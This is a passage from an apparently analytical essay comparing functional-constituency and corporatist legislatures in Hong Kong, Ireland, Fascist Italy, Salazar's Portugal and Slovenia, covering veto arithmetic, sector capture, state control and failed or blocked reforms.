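Since Beijing's 2021 reform, the 40 members chosen by the Election Committee have formed one voting group, and the 30 functional and 20 geographical members have together formed the other. A legislator's proposal still needs a majority in both.

Functional members therefore lost a veto that belonged to them alone. If everyone is present, 25 votes in the group of 50 can block a proposal. Twenty-five of the 30 functional members could still block it without other members' votes, but the 20 geographical members cannot. The Election Committee's members need only 20 of their 40 votes to block a proposal.

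In practice there is much less to block. *Is Hong Kong's legislature becoming too timid, too tame?*, by Wu, Lin and Wong, counts 117 bills that the council approved after January 2022 without rejecting any. The first defeat came in September 2025, when members voted 71 to 14 against a government bill to recognise same-sex partnerships. The main parties opposed the bill, so split voting did not cause the defeat. Andrew Leung, the council's president, has conceded that its work is now "boring", according to the South China Morning Post.

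### Ninety days in the Seanad

The Seanad can delay an ordinary bill for 90 days and a money bill for 21. It has defeated two government bills since 1937, according to *Seanad Éireann* (Lynch and Groves, 2022). One would have replaced proportional representation with first-past-the-post elections, and the other concerned pawnbrokers. The government put the electoral change to a referendum in 1959 anyway, and voters rejected it. Catherine McGuinness, a later senator, thought the Seanad's vote had influenced them.

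Senators have a practical reason not to defeat bills. If they reject one, they lose any changes they have persuaded the minister to accept, and the Dáil can pass the original version after the delay. Speaking privately to the minister usually achieves more. Ministers often agree with a point in debate and return with their own amendment, which is one reason counting successful opposition amendments understates the Seanad's influence.

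The upper house that de Valera abolished in 1936 was more powerful than its successor. It could delay bills for nine months, a limit raised to 18 months in 1928. It amended 182 of the 489 government bills it received, or 37 per cent. Its successor amended 157 of 743, or 21 per cent, between 1938 and 1966. Weaker powers may explain some of the drop, but the old house also had far more independent members, and both figures include minor corrections as well as changes of policy.

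Lynch and Groves, who work for the Irish parliament, argue that senators bring useful expertise. Former ministers agree with them, although ministers may be inclined to praise a house that rarely defeats them. Private members' bills offer a more concrete test. Seventeen bills that senators introduced have become law since 1922, and 11 of those date from 2008 or later. Sorting the 11 by how their main sponsor reached the Seanad gives this result:

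| Route into the Seanad | Seats | Bills enacted since 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| University graduates' votes | 6 | 5 |
| Appointment by the Taoiseach | 11 | 3 |
| Vocational panels | 43 | 3 |

University senators hold a tenth of the seats but sponsored almost half of the bills. Counting unsuccessful bills too, they were nine of the 13 senators who had introduced the most private members' bills by February 2021. One successful bill, from the cancer specialist John Crown, banned smoking in cars carrying children.

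Eleven bills is a small number, and a bill's fate depends heavily on government support. Panel senators from the governing parties may prefer to lobby a minister in private. Some panel senators have also produced useful laws, such as Mark Daly's act recognising Irish Sign Language. But the strongest evidence of expertise in the Seanad comes from members who did not stand for a vocational panel and were not elected by politicians.

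Since 2021 panel and university senators have had the right to propose debates on subjects related to their panel or university. One of the first two debates was about bullying and sexual harassment in colleges, and the other was about maternity and paternity leave for county and city councillors, who are most of the panel senators' voters. Councillors' leave was a legitimate subject because local government falls within the Administrative Panel's field, and better leave might bring more women into politics. The choice also suggests that panel senators hear about councillors' problems in particular.

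### Telling capture from representation

Miriam Lau, who represented Hong Kong's transport sector, moved a motion in November 2004 to cut the duty on diesel, and the council passed it with an amendment. Webb complained that diesel duty was already far lower than petrol duty, but a transport member who asks for cheaper fuel is doing what the system's designers intended. An outcome that benefits a sector at everyone else's expense is a reason to dislike functional constituencies, but it doesn't show that anyone has captured one.

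Two comparisons help to tell these apart. Public opinion and the votes of geographical members show whether a sector member is departing from what the wider public wants. A survey of people in the sector, including those without a vote, shows whether the member is doing so on their behalf. Suppose that most of the public supports a new law:

| Most people in the sector | Sector's member | Likely explanation |
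|---|---|---|
| Support it | Supports it | No conflict, so the vote reveals little |
| Oppose it | Opposes it | Representation, at the public's expense |
| Support it | Opposes it | Capture, if a narrower group benefits |
| Oppose it | Supports it | Concern for the public, or pressure from a party or the government |

The catering member in 2004 had opposed a smoking ban in restaurants, which China Brief attributes to the many restaurant companies that did not want one. This is a hard case because he was representing his electors faithfully. The waiters who breathed the smoke worked in the trade but could not vote for the seat, and the debate does not seem to have included a survey of them. If most of them wanted the ban, the rules on who could vote had already given the seat to a narrow interest before the member cast a vote.

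Functional members could also take the opposite side. In October 2004 Bernard Chan, who represented insurance companies, moved a motion for a total smoking ban in workplaces, and the council passed an amended version. Insurers may benefit when fewer people fall ill, but the motion also served the public.

There is some evidence of sectors' views on the minimum wage. A 2005 survey that Wong takes from Oxfam, a charity that campaigned for the law, found that 59 per cent of interviewees and nearly 60 per cent of entrepreneurs supported a minimum wage. If that is right, business members who kept opposing it went against the majority view in their own sectors. But a software company that pays everyone at least HK$50 an hour can support a minimum wage at no cost, and the figure for restaurant owners may have been very different.

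Cheung, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Functional constituency members in Hong Kong's Legislative Council*, also used the minimum wage as a case study, tracing functional members' votes, speeches and motions from 1999 to 2012. They counted protection for the most vulnerable people as part of the public interest. That is a reasonable standard for judging a legislator, but it doesn't measure how accurately a member represents a sector, and the two can conflict.

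Attendance is easier to measure. The South China Morning Post's *Easy come* found that four of the six members who voted least in the 2009–10 session were functional members who had won their seats unopposed. A member who rarely votes is of little use to a sector, though a narrow group may be satisfied if the member attends the votes it cares about.

The professions, whose large electorates often chose opponents of the government, are the best evidence that functional seats are not always captured. But members who opposed the government did not necessarily represent their sectors. In 1999 four of the 13 Democrats on the council held functional seats, elected by teachers, social workers, health workers and the information technology sector. None of the four supported the minimum wage that year, and all four voted against it in 2000, as most of their party did. It is unlikely that most social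 workers agreed with them. The four members may have followed their party as closely as business members followed the government.

Members elected by the professions could still be outvoted within the functional group. In 2012 the constituencies for education, law, accountancy, medicine, health services, engineering, architecture and social welfare together cast about 134,000 votes and filled eight of the group's 35 seats. If the 16 members who had won unopposed all voted the same way, they needed only two more members to block a legislator's proposal.

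## Keeping sector bodies independent of the government

Governments can get loyal sector members without persuading or frightening anyone, because they usually decide which organisations may speak for a sector.

A government that chooses which sector body fills a seat can largely decide who gets it, even if the body's own election is honest. For example, a health ministry might give nurses a seat in a chamber, to be filled by the recognised nurses' association. Two associations apply for recognition. One led a strike last year, and the other has 300 members and a chairman who used to work for the minister. The ministry finds a mistake in the strikers' paperwork and recognises the smaller association, whose 300 members then elect the nurses' representative.

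Abolishing licences would not solve this problem. Someone would still have to keep out bodies like the Ballingarry tenants' association, and whoever can do that can also keep out genuine ones. Much therefore depends on whether officials must give reasons for refusing a licence, and whether the nurses can appeal to someone the minister did not appoint.

### Schmitter's two kinds of corporatism

Philippe Schmitter, a political scientist who had studied Brazil and Portugal, drew the distinction that most later writers use. In *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (1974), he complained that people used "corporatism" as an insult or as a label for incompatible doctrines, and he defined it by how organisations deal with the state. In a corporatist system, a limited number of organisations each represent one functional category of people. Membership is compulsory, and the organisations form a hierarchy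 and do not compete. The state recognises or creates them and gives each a monopoly on speaking for its category, in return for some control over whom they choose as leaders and what they demand.

Under pluralism, which most American political scientists then took for granted, any number of voluntary groups compete for members and influence. The state does not license them or interfere with their leaders.

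Sweden, a democracy, and Portugal, a dictatorship, both fitted the definition of corporatism. Schmitter therefore split the concept in two, following Mihail Manoilesco, a Romanian theorist of the 1930s. In societal corporatism, the organisations won their position themselves and the state depends on them, whereas in state corporatism, the state created the organisations or brought them under its control, and they depend on it. Each feature of the definition can come about in either way.

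| Feature | Grown from society | Imposed by the state |
|---|---|---|
| Limited number of bodies | Existing bodies agree to shut out newcomers | The government restricts the number |
| One body per category | Rivals merge or die out | The state abolishes rivals |
| Compulsory membership | Social pressure, dues taken from pay, services people need | A labour code or decree |
| No competition | Entrenched leaders, or voluntary agreements between bodies | Constant state arbitration and repression |
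| Hierarchy | Organisations grow and consolidate | The state centralises them by decree |
| Separate functions | Bodies agree not to poach each other's members | The state draws the occupational categories |
| State recognition | Officials cannot ignore the body | The body needs recognition in order to exist |
| Monopoly | The body wins it | The state grants it |
| Limits on leaders and demands | Both sides agree on them | The state dictates them |

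The ministry in the nurses' example is practising state corporatism. It would be societal corporatism if nearly every nurse had joined the same union over 50 years and the ministry had given that union a seat because hospitals could not run without its cooperation. The two seats might look identical in the law. Schmitter made the same point about whole countries, saying that the two types have a similar structure at any given moment but differ in how they developed and who has power over whom.

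He placed Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Norway and Denmark in the societal group, where parties competed in real elections. He placed Fascist Italy, Portugal, Spain, Brazil and Greece in the state group, where governments tended to hold only token elections or none. In *Theories and practices of neocorporatism*, Streeck (2005) later described the bodies that dictatorships set up as "transmission belts of a governing party".

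Schmitter deliberately left sector chambers out of his definition of corporatism. Weimar Germany had one without being very corporatist in other ways, and Portugal was thoroughly corporatist but gave its chamber no power to decide anything. The allocation of a chamber's seats is therefore weak evidence of its independence, much weaker than how the ministry treats the organisations that send the members.

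### Italy's appointed legislature

Mussolini's government had controlled Italy's sector organisations for more than a decade before it gave them a chamber. A 1926 law banned strikes and in practice left only Fascist unions with legal recognition. A 1928 electoral law let unions, employers' confederations and other approved bodies propose names for the Chamber of Deputies. The Fascist Grand Council, the party's highest body, picked 400 names, and voters could only accept or reject the whole list. In 1930 the National Council of Corporations became a constitutional body, headed by Mussolini and made up of his appointees. The government added 22 corporations in 1934, one for each branch of the economy.

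The Chamber of Fasces and Corporations abolished the vote on the list. It opened on 23 March 1939 with 682 members, of whom 525 came from the National Council of Corporations, 139 from the party's national council and 18 from the Grand Council. Members held their seats because they held another post, and lost the seat if they lost the post. The chamber therefore had no terms of office, and the regime could remove a legislator by dismissing him from his other post. Mussolini also had to confirm every member by decree.

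The corporations supplied 77 per cent of the members. That figure exaggerates their weight, because the party also had its own representatives inside the corporations.

Government control weakened unions more than employers. The government licensed both, but factory owners who joined the party kept their factories, and the government needed what they produced, especially once Italy was at war. This gave businesses a strong position when they lobbied the chamber's committees. Union officials could not call strikes, so they had much less to bargain with.

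### Portugal's advisers

António Salazar's early drafts of the Portuguese constitution gave sector organisations far more power than they eventually got. *O corporativismo e as instituições do salazarismo* (Ferreira, 2008) traces the changes through 1932. In an early version, corporations and provincial councils would have elected both houses of parliament. Later drafts let citizens elect first half the deputies and then all of them, and moved the sector organisations to a separate body that could only advise. Ferreira concludes that corporatism was mainly useful to Salazar as an alternative to the liberalism and parliamentary government he disliked.

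When the Corporative Chamber first met in January 1935, some members wanted it to be a place where the leaders of unions and guilds (the official employers' bodies) could deal with one another. Others wanted small, separate groups that would give advice when asked. The second view, which matched Salazar's plans, prevailed. The full chamber usually met once a year.

Ferreira's account of the first decade shows how many hands a union leader had to pass through before he could influence a bill:

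1. A government department approved the union's statutes and recognised its elected leaders, or appointed them itself. It could also suspend or dissolve the union and dismiss its leaders, and it used these powers fairly often.
2. At the start of each parliament, the Corporative Council, a small committee of ministers under Salazar, settled the chamber's internal structure and decided which organisations' representatives could enter.
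3. The leaders of the chosen organisations took their seats next to experts whom the government had appointed individually.
4. When a bill arrived, the chamber's president chose the sections that would discuss it in private. Until 1945 Salazar chose them himself when the government was the one asking for advice.
5. The group named one member as rapporteur, who wrote the report and had the casting vote in a tie.

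The chamber's members did elect their president, but by then ministers had already influenced who the members were.

Cardoso and Ferreira, in *The Corporatist Chamber of the 'New State' in Portugal*, studied all 533 reports that the chamber issued between 1935 and 1974. Only 183 of its 1,047 members wrote one. A quarter of these rapporteurs came from the sections for organised interests, including unions and guilds, although those sections had most of the members. About a third of the rapporteurs taught at universities, 27 per cent were company directors and 21 per cent had held government office.

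The reports were often careful and critical. Members could disagree with ministers because the groups met in private, and some of the people they consulted were openly hostile to the regime. Most reports proposed changes. They were toughest on bills from ordinary deputies, and recommended rejecting some of them altogether. Only two reports recommended rejecting a government proposal outright, and the government accepted the advice both times. This record is respectable for a committee of experts, but less impressive for a body that was supposed to speak for workers and employers when their interests clashed with the state's.

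Labour questions rarely came before the chamber. Cardoso and Ferreira put only 30 of the 533 reports, fewer than 6 per cent, under corporatism, a heading that covered unions, labour relations and social insurance. Ministers settled many of these matters without going through parliament, so the government seldom asked union leaders about the subject they knew best. Marcello Caetano, who later succeeded Salazar, admitted in 1950 that Portugal was "a corporatist State in name, but not in fact".

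Industrial policy is the best evidence of who benefited. Under a 1931 law, firms in many industries needed official permission to open or expand. Cardoso and Ferreira think the permits often protected established firms from competitors and kept some unviable ones in business. The chamber reviewed the system in 1937. Its rapporteur, Ruy Ulrich, wanted to correct the law's mistakes but accepted that the state had to direct the economy. About 14 years later Pedro Teotónio Pereira, one of the regime's founding ministers, argued in another report that certain industries needed more freedom. The permit system remained in place after both reports, and by the late 1960s it had affected about 60 per cent of industrial firms.

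Established firms benefited from this, but they cannot have got the permit law by capturing the chamber, which was created four years after the law. Ministers already listened to them. Ulrich's report gave the policy a scholarly defence, which would have been harder to write for a chamber where excluded firms, or the people they would have employed, had seats.

In 1959 Portugal's Corporative Chamber gained a part in choosing the president. General Humberto Delgado had badly frightened the regime by running against it for president the year before, and the government then abolished direct presidential elections and gave the choice to a college that included the chamber's members. Cardoso and Ferreira say this increased the chamber's effective power, although Ferreira, writing alone, had said it did not. His earlier judgement seems better, because the new voters largely owed their places to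 the government whose candidate they were electing. *A Câmara Corporativa no Estado Novo*, a doctoral thesis, similarly treats the chamber as part of the dictator's system of advisers and finds that the sector organisations had little influence on its work.

### Slovenia's veto and the council's president

Slovenia is a democracy, and its National Council regularly opposes the government. Of the council's 18 functional members, four represent employers, four represent employees, four represent farmers, crafts and independent professions, and six represent non-commercial work such as education, research and health care. The 22 local members form a majority without them.

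The organisations choose electors, who then choose the members. The state election commission (Državna volilna komisija, 2022) published the number of electors each organisation had at the latest election, in November 2022. On the list for social welfare, a professional chamber had eight, a federation of societies for blind and partially sighted people had seven, and many disability groups had one each. The list had 59 electors for a single seat. A party that wanted the seat could easily contact all of them, but they were people picked by charities and professional bodies, not people licensed by a minister.

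Parties can influence the local seats more easily because municipal councils choose the electors, and parties already compete for places on those councils. The smallest local district had six electors in 2022, and officials drew lots to settle ties in three of the 22 local contests. Zagorc and Štrus call the election rules loose and inconsistent in *Ohlapna in nedosledna ureditev volitev v državni svet*, and note that each of the first four elections led to court cases.

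Lukšič writes in *Politične doktrine v Ustavi Republike Slovenije* that Slovenia's constitution mentions parties only briefly and negatively, and he traces some of its checks on party politics to corporatist ideas. All seven presidents of the National Council have nevertheless had party ties. In 2022 only 16 of the 40 councillors kept their seats, STA's *Newly elected National Council featuring many new names* reports, and the outgoing president was not among them. The new councillors chose Marko Lotrič, a businessman who represents employers, as president.

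Lotrič also came to lead a party, Fokus, which joined the coalition of the prime minister, Janez Janša, in 2026. Opponents mainly worried that the same man would help to govern and preside over a body that checks the government, and that the council would use its veto less. When the council sends a law back, the lower house needs 46 votes to pass it again, which a minority government may not have. Asta Vrečko, a leader of the left-wing party Levica, said in May that the council had used its veto 27 times during the previous government's term, and doubted that it would be so active under Lotrič (*Levica k odstopu pozvala predsednika DS Marka Lotriča* (2026)). Levica had belonged to that government, so she was defending a power that others had mostly used against her own side.

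The lower house can override the council's veto. In October 2022 the council vetoed a law allowing same-sex marriage, and the lower house passed it again a week later.

In October 2026, the employees' and non-commercial groups, which have ten seats between them, asked the council to remove Lotrič. They objected that he also chaired the government's strategic council for the economy, according to Slovenske novice's *Lotriča želeli odstaviti, a jim ni uspelo!* In the debate, Branimir Štrukelj, an employees' representative, called the relationship between the council and the coalition "incestuous". Lotrič replied that every veto proposal from a councillor had reached the agenda without delay, and that everyone in the room represented an interest group, not a party. Members from the employers' and local groups supported him.

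Councillors voted 19 to 18 in a secret ballot to remove Lotrič, but he kept his post because removal needed 21 votes, a majority of all 40 members (Slovenske novice's *Lotrič prestal glasovanje*). At least nine councillors from outside the two complaining groups must have voted to remove him. The anti-corruption commission had said it would make recommendations about the risks of holding both posts, and had then announced in June that doing so broke no rules.

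Employers' organisations, not ministers, put Lotrič on the council, more than three years before his party entered government, so Schmitter's state corporatism describes the case poorly. It looks more like a sector's representative gaining a place in the coalition while keeping his seat on the body that checks it. Employers may like this arrangement, but the members who represent employees have reason to object, because their influence depends on the council's willingness to use its veto.

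Counting vetoes under the new government would help to settle whether Vrečko was right, but the total alone could mislead, because employers and mayors may simply prefer Janša's laws to his predecessor's. A better test would be how often the council refuses to veto laws that the employees' or non-commercial groups want to send back, and whether members who supported similar vetoes before 2026 now change sides.

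According to an official document on the government's portal gov.si, the council's design prevents any single interest from dominating. This is true of the functional groups, none of which has more than six seats, but the local members could outvote all the functional ones if they agreed with each other. The best evidence of independence is that councillors can protest without losing their seats. In April 2026 the employees' members walked out during an address by the new speaker of the lower house and kept their seats, according to the news report *Stevanović* (2026). A member of Mussolini's chamber who did the same would have risked the job that gave him his seat.

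### Hong Kong's screened candidates

Many of Hong Kong's professional bodies, business chambers and unions formed without the government creating them, much as in Schmitter's societal type. Since 2021 the authorities have controlled the seats mainly by screening people who apply to stand, and also by rewriting the electoral rolls.

A functional constituency candidate needs support within the constituency and nominations from every sector of the Election Committee, one of which consists of Hong Kong members of national political bodies and organisations. The Candidate Eligibility Review Committee then decides whether each candidate will uphold the Basic Law and be loyal to the Hong Kong government. It acts on opinions from a national security committee, which relies on a police review, and candidates cannot challenge the resulting decisions in court. The chief executive appoints the reviewers,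 who also decide who may stand for the Election Committee, which elects the chief executive. A fairly small group can therefore keep approving one another, though Beijing makes the final appointment of the chief executive.

Every functional seat was contested under these rules in December 2025, as were most of the seats in the Election Committee poll of 22 November 2026. *Vote count completed* (2026), the official announcement, gives 5,640 voters and a turnout of 98.79 per cent, which implies 5,709 electors. The Standard reports that 856 candidates competed for 723 seats in 31 subsectors, while 259 people won unopposed in five others. In the previous Election Committee election, 23 subsectors had no contest.

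John Lee, the chief executive, called the poll "healthy competition among patriots" and the committee broadly representative. Beijing's office in the city pointed to the record turnout and the variety of candidates, who included Olympic medallists, musicians with disabilities and executives of foreign banks. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports these claims without criticism. Stated fairly, the official case is that people who know a field chose among several qualified candidates, in more subsectors than before, and that the counting was orderly. A voter interviewed by The Standard also welcomed the wider choice.

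The number of contests did increase, but most were not very tight. Only 133 candidates lost, so 84 per cent of those in contested subsectors won. There was about one elected committee member for every eight electors. Some races were tighter, such as one with 25 candidates for 15 seats.

Critics doubt that contests of this kind show independence, because the authorities had approved everyone on the ballot. Their objections to the choice of electors are older. Webb-site's *Getting to 601* (2020) calculated how a candidate backed by Beijing could win the chief executive election under the rules before the overhaul. Subsectors with only 11,340 of the 246,440 electors filled 602 of the committee's 1,200 seats. Farming and fishing had 60 seats for 154 electors, while education had 30 for 80,643. David Webb, who wrote the site, argued that sectors received more seats the more they depended on government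 policies and subsidies, because that dependence made them easier to influence.

Lau, a South China Morning Post reporter, found in *Hong Kong electoral overhaul* that at least four of the new corporate electors had directors mostly based in mainland China. One was a technology firm whose only two directors were both from the mainland. At least 14 listed bodies were less than three years old, although the government had made three years the general minimum for corporate electors. Some people had seen that minimum as a way to exclude unions founded by opposition supporters after the 2019 protests. The exceptions show that the government could waive its own rule for bodies it wanted on the list, though they do not prove bad faith, since a research centre in a new industry may have a good reason for being young.

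Established business families still did well in 2026, so tighter control from Beijing has evidently not driven out the tycoons. The Standard lists Christopher Kwok of Sun Hung Kai Properties among the winners. Webb's 2005 study found that the company had stakes in 11 Transport electors. Daryl Ng, the chairman of Sino Group, also won. His father, Robert Ng, had cast or controlled about 40 votes in 1998. The chief executive of the MTR Corporation, a railway company whose main shareholder is the government, won as well.

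### Signs of control from above

A seat captured by large firms and a seat controlled by the government can often produce the same vote, because large firms and governments often want the same thing. The seats differ in who can punish the member and in what happens when the firms and the government disagree.

| What to check | Control from above | Capture by part of the sector |
|---|---|---|
| Who can end the member's career | Ministers, the ruling party or official reviewers | A few firms or association officers |
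| Whom the licensing body turns away | The government's critics | Rivals of the established firms |
| The largest firms oppose a government bill | The member votes for it | The member votes against it |
| The government changes | Members or licensed bodies change with it | The same firms keep the seat |
| Votes on subjects outside the sector | Members from different sectors vote alike | Members go their own ways |

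None of these signs is conclusive on its own. Members from different sectors may vote alike because business people tend to share opinions, and a licensing body may reject a critic whose papers really are not in order. Checking refusals also requires a public list of the bodies and candidates that officials turned away, with reasons. Hong Kong's electoral law makes this difficult, because the most important reviews rely on police information and no judge examines the outcome.

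A bill that large firms oppose is the most useful case, but it may never come to a vote. In Portugal, ministers could avoid a clash over wages by not consulting the chamber about them. In Hong Kong, business won its concessions on the competition bill before members voted on it.

Favours from the government also help show whether it controls a sector's representatives. Webb thought that no chief executive before 2021 dared to end the right of male villagers in the New Territories to build houses on cheap terms, because the villagers' leaders held 26 seats on the Election Committee. He also thought that taxi licence holders could expect protection from new competitors for the same reason. A government that has to keep granting favours in return for votes does not fully control the people who cast them. If Hong Kong's government can now cut these privileges and the sectors' members still vote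 for the cuts, that would be strong evidence that control has passed to the government.

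## Reforming or abolishing a functional chamber

Members of a functional chamber can usually vote on proposals to reform it or abolish their seats. Their self-interest matters most when the law lets them block a change rather than only delay it. The Irish Free State's Seanad voted against its own abolition in 1934, but de Valera's government abolished it two years later. Hong Kong's functional members were much harder to bypass.

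### Two-thirds of the council

From the handover until 2021, any change to how Hong Kong formed its Legislative Council needed the votes of two-thirds of all members, the chief executive's consent and Beijing's acceptance. When the council had 60 members, that meant 40 votes. Only 30 members held geographical seats, so at least ten functional members had to agree, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for Democracy in Hong Kong*.

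In a January 2010 reply, published as the Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau's *LCQ2*, Hong Kong officials acknowledged that any reform would need support from both functional and directly elected members. Some people wanted to abolish the functional seats, and others wanted to keep them but let the whole public choose between candidates nominated by the sectors. A third proposal was to phase the seats out, but officials had heard that this would start a dispute over which sectors should lose theirs first.

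The two-thirds rule also let 21 members block a change, and the pro-democracy camp usually had more than that. In 2005 the government proposed enlarging the Election Committee from 800 to 1,600 and adding ten seats, five geographical and five functional, with the functional seats going to the district councils. On 21 December the package got 34 votes, six short of two-thirds, with 24 against. Teddy Ng (2005), in *HK opposition reject election reform package*, also records one abstention.

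In the Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau's *Government responds to Human Rights Watch World Report*, officials said that under the plan voters would have chosen almost 60 per cent of the council, directly or indirectly. The 35 geographical seats and the district councils' six add up to 41 of 70, which matches that figure. Opponents replied that the plan added functional seats, gave unelected district councillors a place on the Election Committee and set no timetable for universal suffrage. Radio Free Asia's *Hong Kong Rejects Beijing-backed Political Reforms* (2005) quotes one opponent calling it "shoddy goods".

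Most functional members supported the 2005 plan, which would have added functional seats. Legislators who wanted to abolish those seats voted it down.

### The five seats of 2010

In December 2007 Beijing ruled out universal suffrage for the 2012 elections and required the council to keep equal numbers of geographical and functional seats. It said the public might elect the chief executive in 2017 and the whole council after that, in 2020 at the earliest. The government then proposed a similar plan for ten new seats, except that only elected district councillors would choose the five functional members.

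All 23 pro-democracy members reportedly pledged to vote against it. Five of them resigned in January 2010 to force by-elections that they hoped would serve as a referendum on universal suffrage. All five won their seats back, but turnout was only 17.2 per cent. According to the Congressional Research Service, some observers thought the low turnout convinced Beijing that a compromise was possible.

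The Democratic Party had asked for three things: no higher hurdle for nominating a chief executive, a promise to abolish functional constituencies by 2020, and a popular vote for the five new seats. It got all but the promise of abolition. Elected district councillors would nominate the candidates for the new seats, and everyone without another functional vote could choose between them. The South China Morning Post's *Cheers and jeers for political reform vote* put the number of these voters at about 3.2 million.

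Donald Tsang, the chief executive, announced the deal two days before the council was due to vote. In his speech, reproduced in *Step towards advancing democracy* (Tsang 2010), he admitted that the original package had been a few votes short and praised the altruism of the business parties, which had put aside their reservations. The motion on the council passed by 46 votes to 12 on 25 June. Annie Lam, in *Pan-democratic split gets reform package through*, counts eight Democratic Party votes in favour, without which it would have fallen two votes short.

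The deal split the pro-democracy camp. Martin Lee, a founder of the Democratic Party, opposed it, and another founder, Andrew Cheng, resigned from the party. Albert Ho, the party's chairman, said people who wanted faster progress were fed up with squabbling.

The University of Hong Kong's Centre for Comparative and Public Law supported adding seats for district council members partly because universal suffrage would later need a two-thirds vote. The table shows how popularly elected functional members changed the numbers, assuming they and all the geographical members would vote for abolition.

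| | Council of 60 | Council of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed for reform | 40 | 47 |
| Geographical members | 30 | 35 |
| Popularly elected functional members | 0 | 5 |
| Other functional members needed | 10 | 7 |
| Votes needed to block reform | 21 | 24 |

Reformers would have needed three fewer votes from the traditional sectors. The gain was small, because the sectors still had 30 members and needed only 24 to block reform. The business parties' altruism reduced their share of the council, but they lost no seats.

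### Why adding seats was easier than changing rolls

Nobody lost a seat through the 2010 package, but changing who could vote for an existing seat threatened its holder. In March 2011, when the council was passing the detailed law, Margaret Ng, who represented lawyers, proposed replacing corporate votes with individual ones in more than ten constituencies. Miriam Lau, the Transport member, opposed this and was unusually frank about why.

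Lau had won the transport seat in 1995, when Patten's reform gave everyone in the industry a vote. According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Official Record of Proceedings* (2011), she told her colleagues that she had beaten four labour candidates only because they split the workers' votes. The candidates of the two main union federations had together won far more votes than she had.

She argued that a functional member should look after the whole industry, that some workers would soon leave for another, and that labour already had strong voices on the council. She was willing to give the vote to directors and managers first, and eventually to everyone in the industry. Her argument has some force, since a union official might well neglect issues such as fuel standards. But she was also implying that most transport workers would probably have chosen somebody else. Alan Leong of the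 Civic Party asked whether bus and taxi drivers were less able than the big bosses to judge what was good for Hong Kong.

Ronny Tong, another opponent of corporate voting, said that Chan Kin-por, the Insurance member, had worried aloud that his position on some issue would offend all his constituents, which were insurance companies. According to Sang Young, a member of the campaign group IT Voice, the sector had about 100,000 workers and 128 registered voters in 2015. He said some of the workers had formed a group to ask for the vote, without which they could not threaten Chan's seat.

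Split voting let the functional members stop Ng's proposals without help, and corporate voting continued.

### The seats disappear

The 2010 deal was meant to be a step towards universal suffrage, but the next reform failed in 2015. The government proposed that the public elect the chief executive from candidates approved by a nominating committee, and pro-democracy members objected to this screening. About 30 supporters of the package walked out less than a minute before the vote, and it lost by 28 to eight, according to Khaosod English's *Beijing Discontent After Hong Kong Rejects Electoral Reforms* (2015). Because Beijing had said that the chief executive's election must come first, the council never voted on whether to abolish functional seats from 2020.

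David Webb had expected the seats to survive in any case. In Webb-site's *Beijing's 2020 vision for LegCo* (2015), he pointed out that 24 members could block abolition and that it was hard to see what Beijing could offer them in return for their seats. He predicted that Beijing would at most let the public vote on candidates the sectors had already picked, with up to 30 votes for each citizen.

In 2021 Beijing reversed course and abolished the five popularly elected functional seats, which had lasted for two elections. The National People's Congress passed a decision on 11 March, and its Standing Committee rewrote the relevant annex of the Basic Law on 30 March. Unlike the proposals of 2005, 2010 and 2015, the change did not need a two-thirds vote in Hong Kong's legislature. Legislators passed the local law on 27 May, after most opposition members had resigned. The Constitutional and Mainland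 Affairs Bureau's *Improving Electoral System (Consolidated Amendments) Bill 2021* (2021) lists both District Council constituencies among those abolished.

The most likely reason is that the opposition had won most of the district councils in November 2019, and only their elected members could nominate candidates for these seats or stand for them. China Daily (2021) reported that in early March 2021 Ngai Ming-tak, a member of a national advisory body, suggested replacing the seats with ones for members of that body. The new constituency for members of national bodies was close to his proposal. Ng and Lau found in *Concession or control* that the overhaul left the opposition's traditional strongholds among the functional constituencies intact but ended its hopes in other trades. That finding covers only who could vote, and every candidate now also had to pass the new vetting.

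### Fourteen reports on the Seanad

Ireland's Seanad can delay reform but not block it. Its members have been safe from reform mainly because governments have not wanted to change a system that benefits the large parties. The 1947 Act was an exception, passed after a bribery scandal made inaction embarrassing.

In 2020 an Irish Times editorial counted 14 reports on reforming the Seanad over the previous 80 years. In RTÉ's *Why reform of Seanad Éireann should start with the electorate*, a lawyer had also counted 14, but over 40 years and including one still being written. They must have counted differently, since people were already writing reports on the Seanad well before the 40-year period began in 1978.

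Enda Kenny's coalition instead tried to abolish the Seanad, as he had promised to do to save money and reduce the number of politicians. The constitution required a referendum, and senators passed the bill to hold one. On 4 October 2013 voters kept the Seanad by 51.7 per cent to 48.3 per cent. The ballot had no reform option, so people who wanted a different Seanad had to vote the same way as people who liked the existing one. The narrow result is therefore poor evidence of support for the panels.

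Kenny then set up a working group under Maurice Manning, a former senator, and limited it to changes that did not need another referendum. The group received 69 submissions, none of which argued for keeping the Seanad as it was. Manning presented its findings to senators in a debate recorded in the Oireachtas's *Report of the Working Group on Seanad Reform 2015*. He criticised an elitist electoral system that excluded most citizens, vocational representation that had "little substance in practice", and a lack of public understanding of what the Seanad was for. He blamed the failure of vocational representation on the laws passed after 1937, not on the constitution.

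The group proposed the following division of the 60 seats:

| Who would choose | Seats |
|---|---|
| Citizens registered for a vocational panel | 30 (six for each panel) |
| Graduates | 6 |
| Councillors and members of parliament | 13 |
| The Taoiseach | 11 |

Each citizen would have one vote, either in a panel or as a graduate. Residents of Northern Ireland and passport holders abroad could vote too. Voters would register online, download a ballot paper and return it by post, as the constitution requires.

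Citizens could have joined any panel they liked, so a nurse might have voted for agricultural senators. Sorting voters by interest rather than occupation would have avoided the need to check who was a farmer. But each panel would have filled six seats however many people registered for it, so a party could have gained an advantage by directing its supporters to the panel with the fewest voters.

Several senators welcomed the report in principle. Denis O'Donovan, who sat on the Agricultural Panel, estimated that an election would cost €15 million to €20 million, doubted that downloaded ballot papers were constitutional, and called it disgraceful to take votes away from councillors. The cost was a reasonable worry, but he had more of a personal stake in defending councillors' votes, since councillors made up most of the electorate that chose panel senators.

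Joe O'Toole, another member of the group, said that reform would not happen unless the Seanad endorsed the report, the Taoiseach set up a commission and the government legislated. A second group, under Michael McDowell, later produced a modified version. Taoiseach Leo Varadkar promised to act on it, but it lapsed at the 2020 general election. The Irish Times editorial noted that parties across the spectrum were unenthusiastic about giving votes to people in Northern Ireland and abroad. They may also have preferred an electorate of party colleagues, whose votes are easier to predict.

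### Graduates wait 45 years

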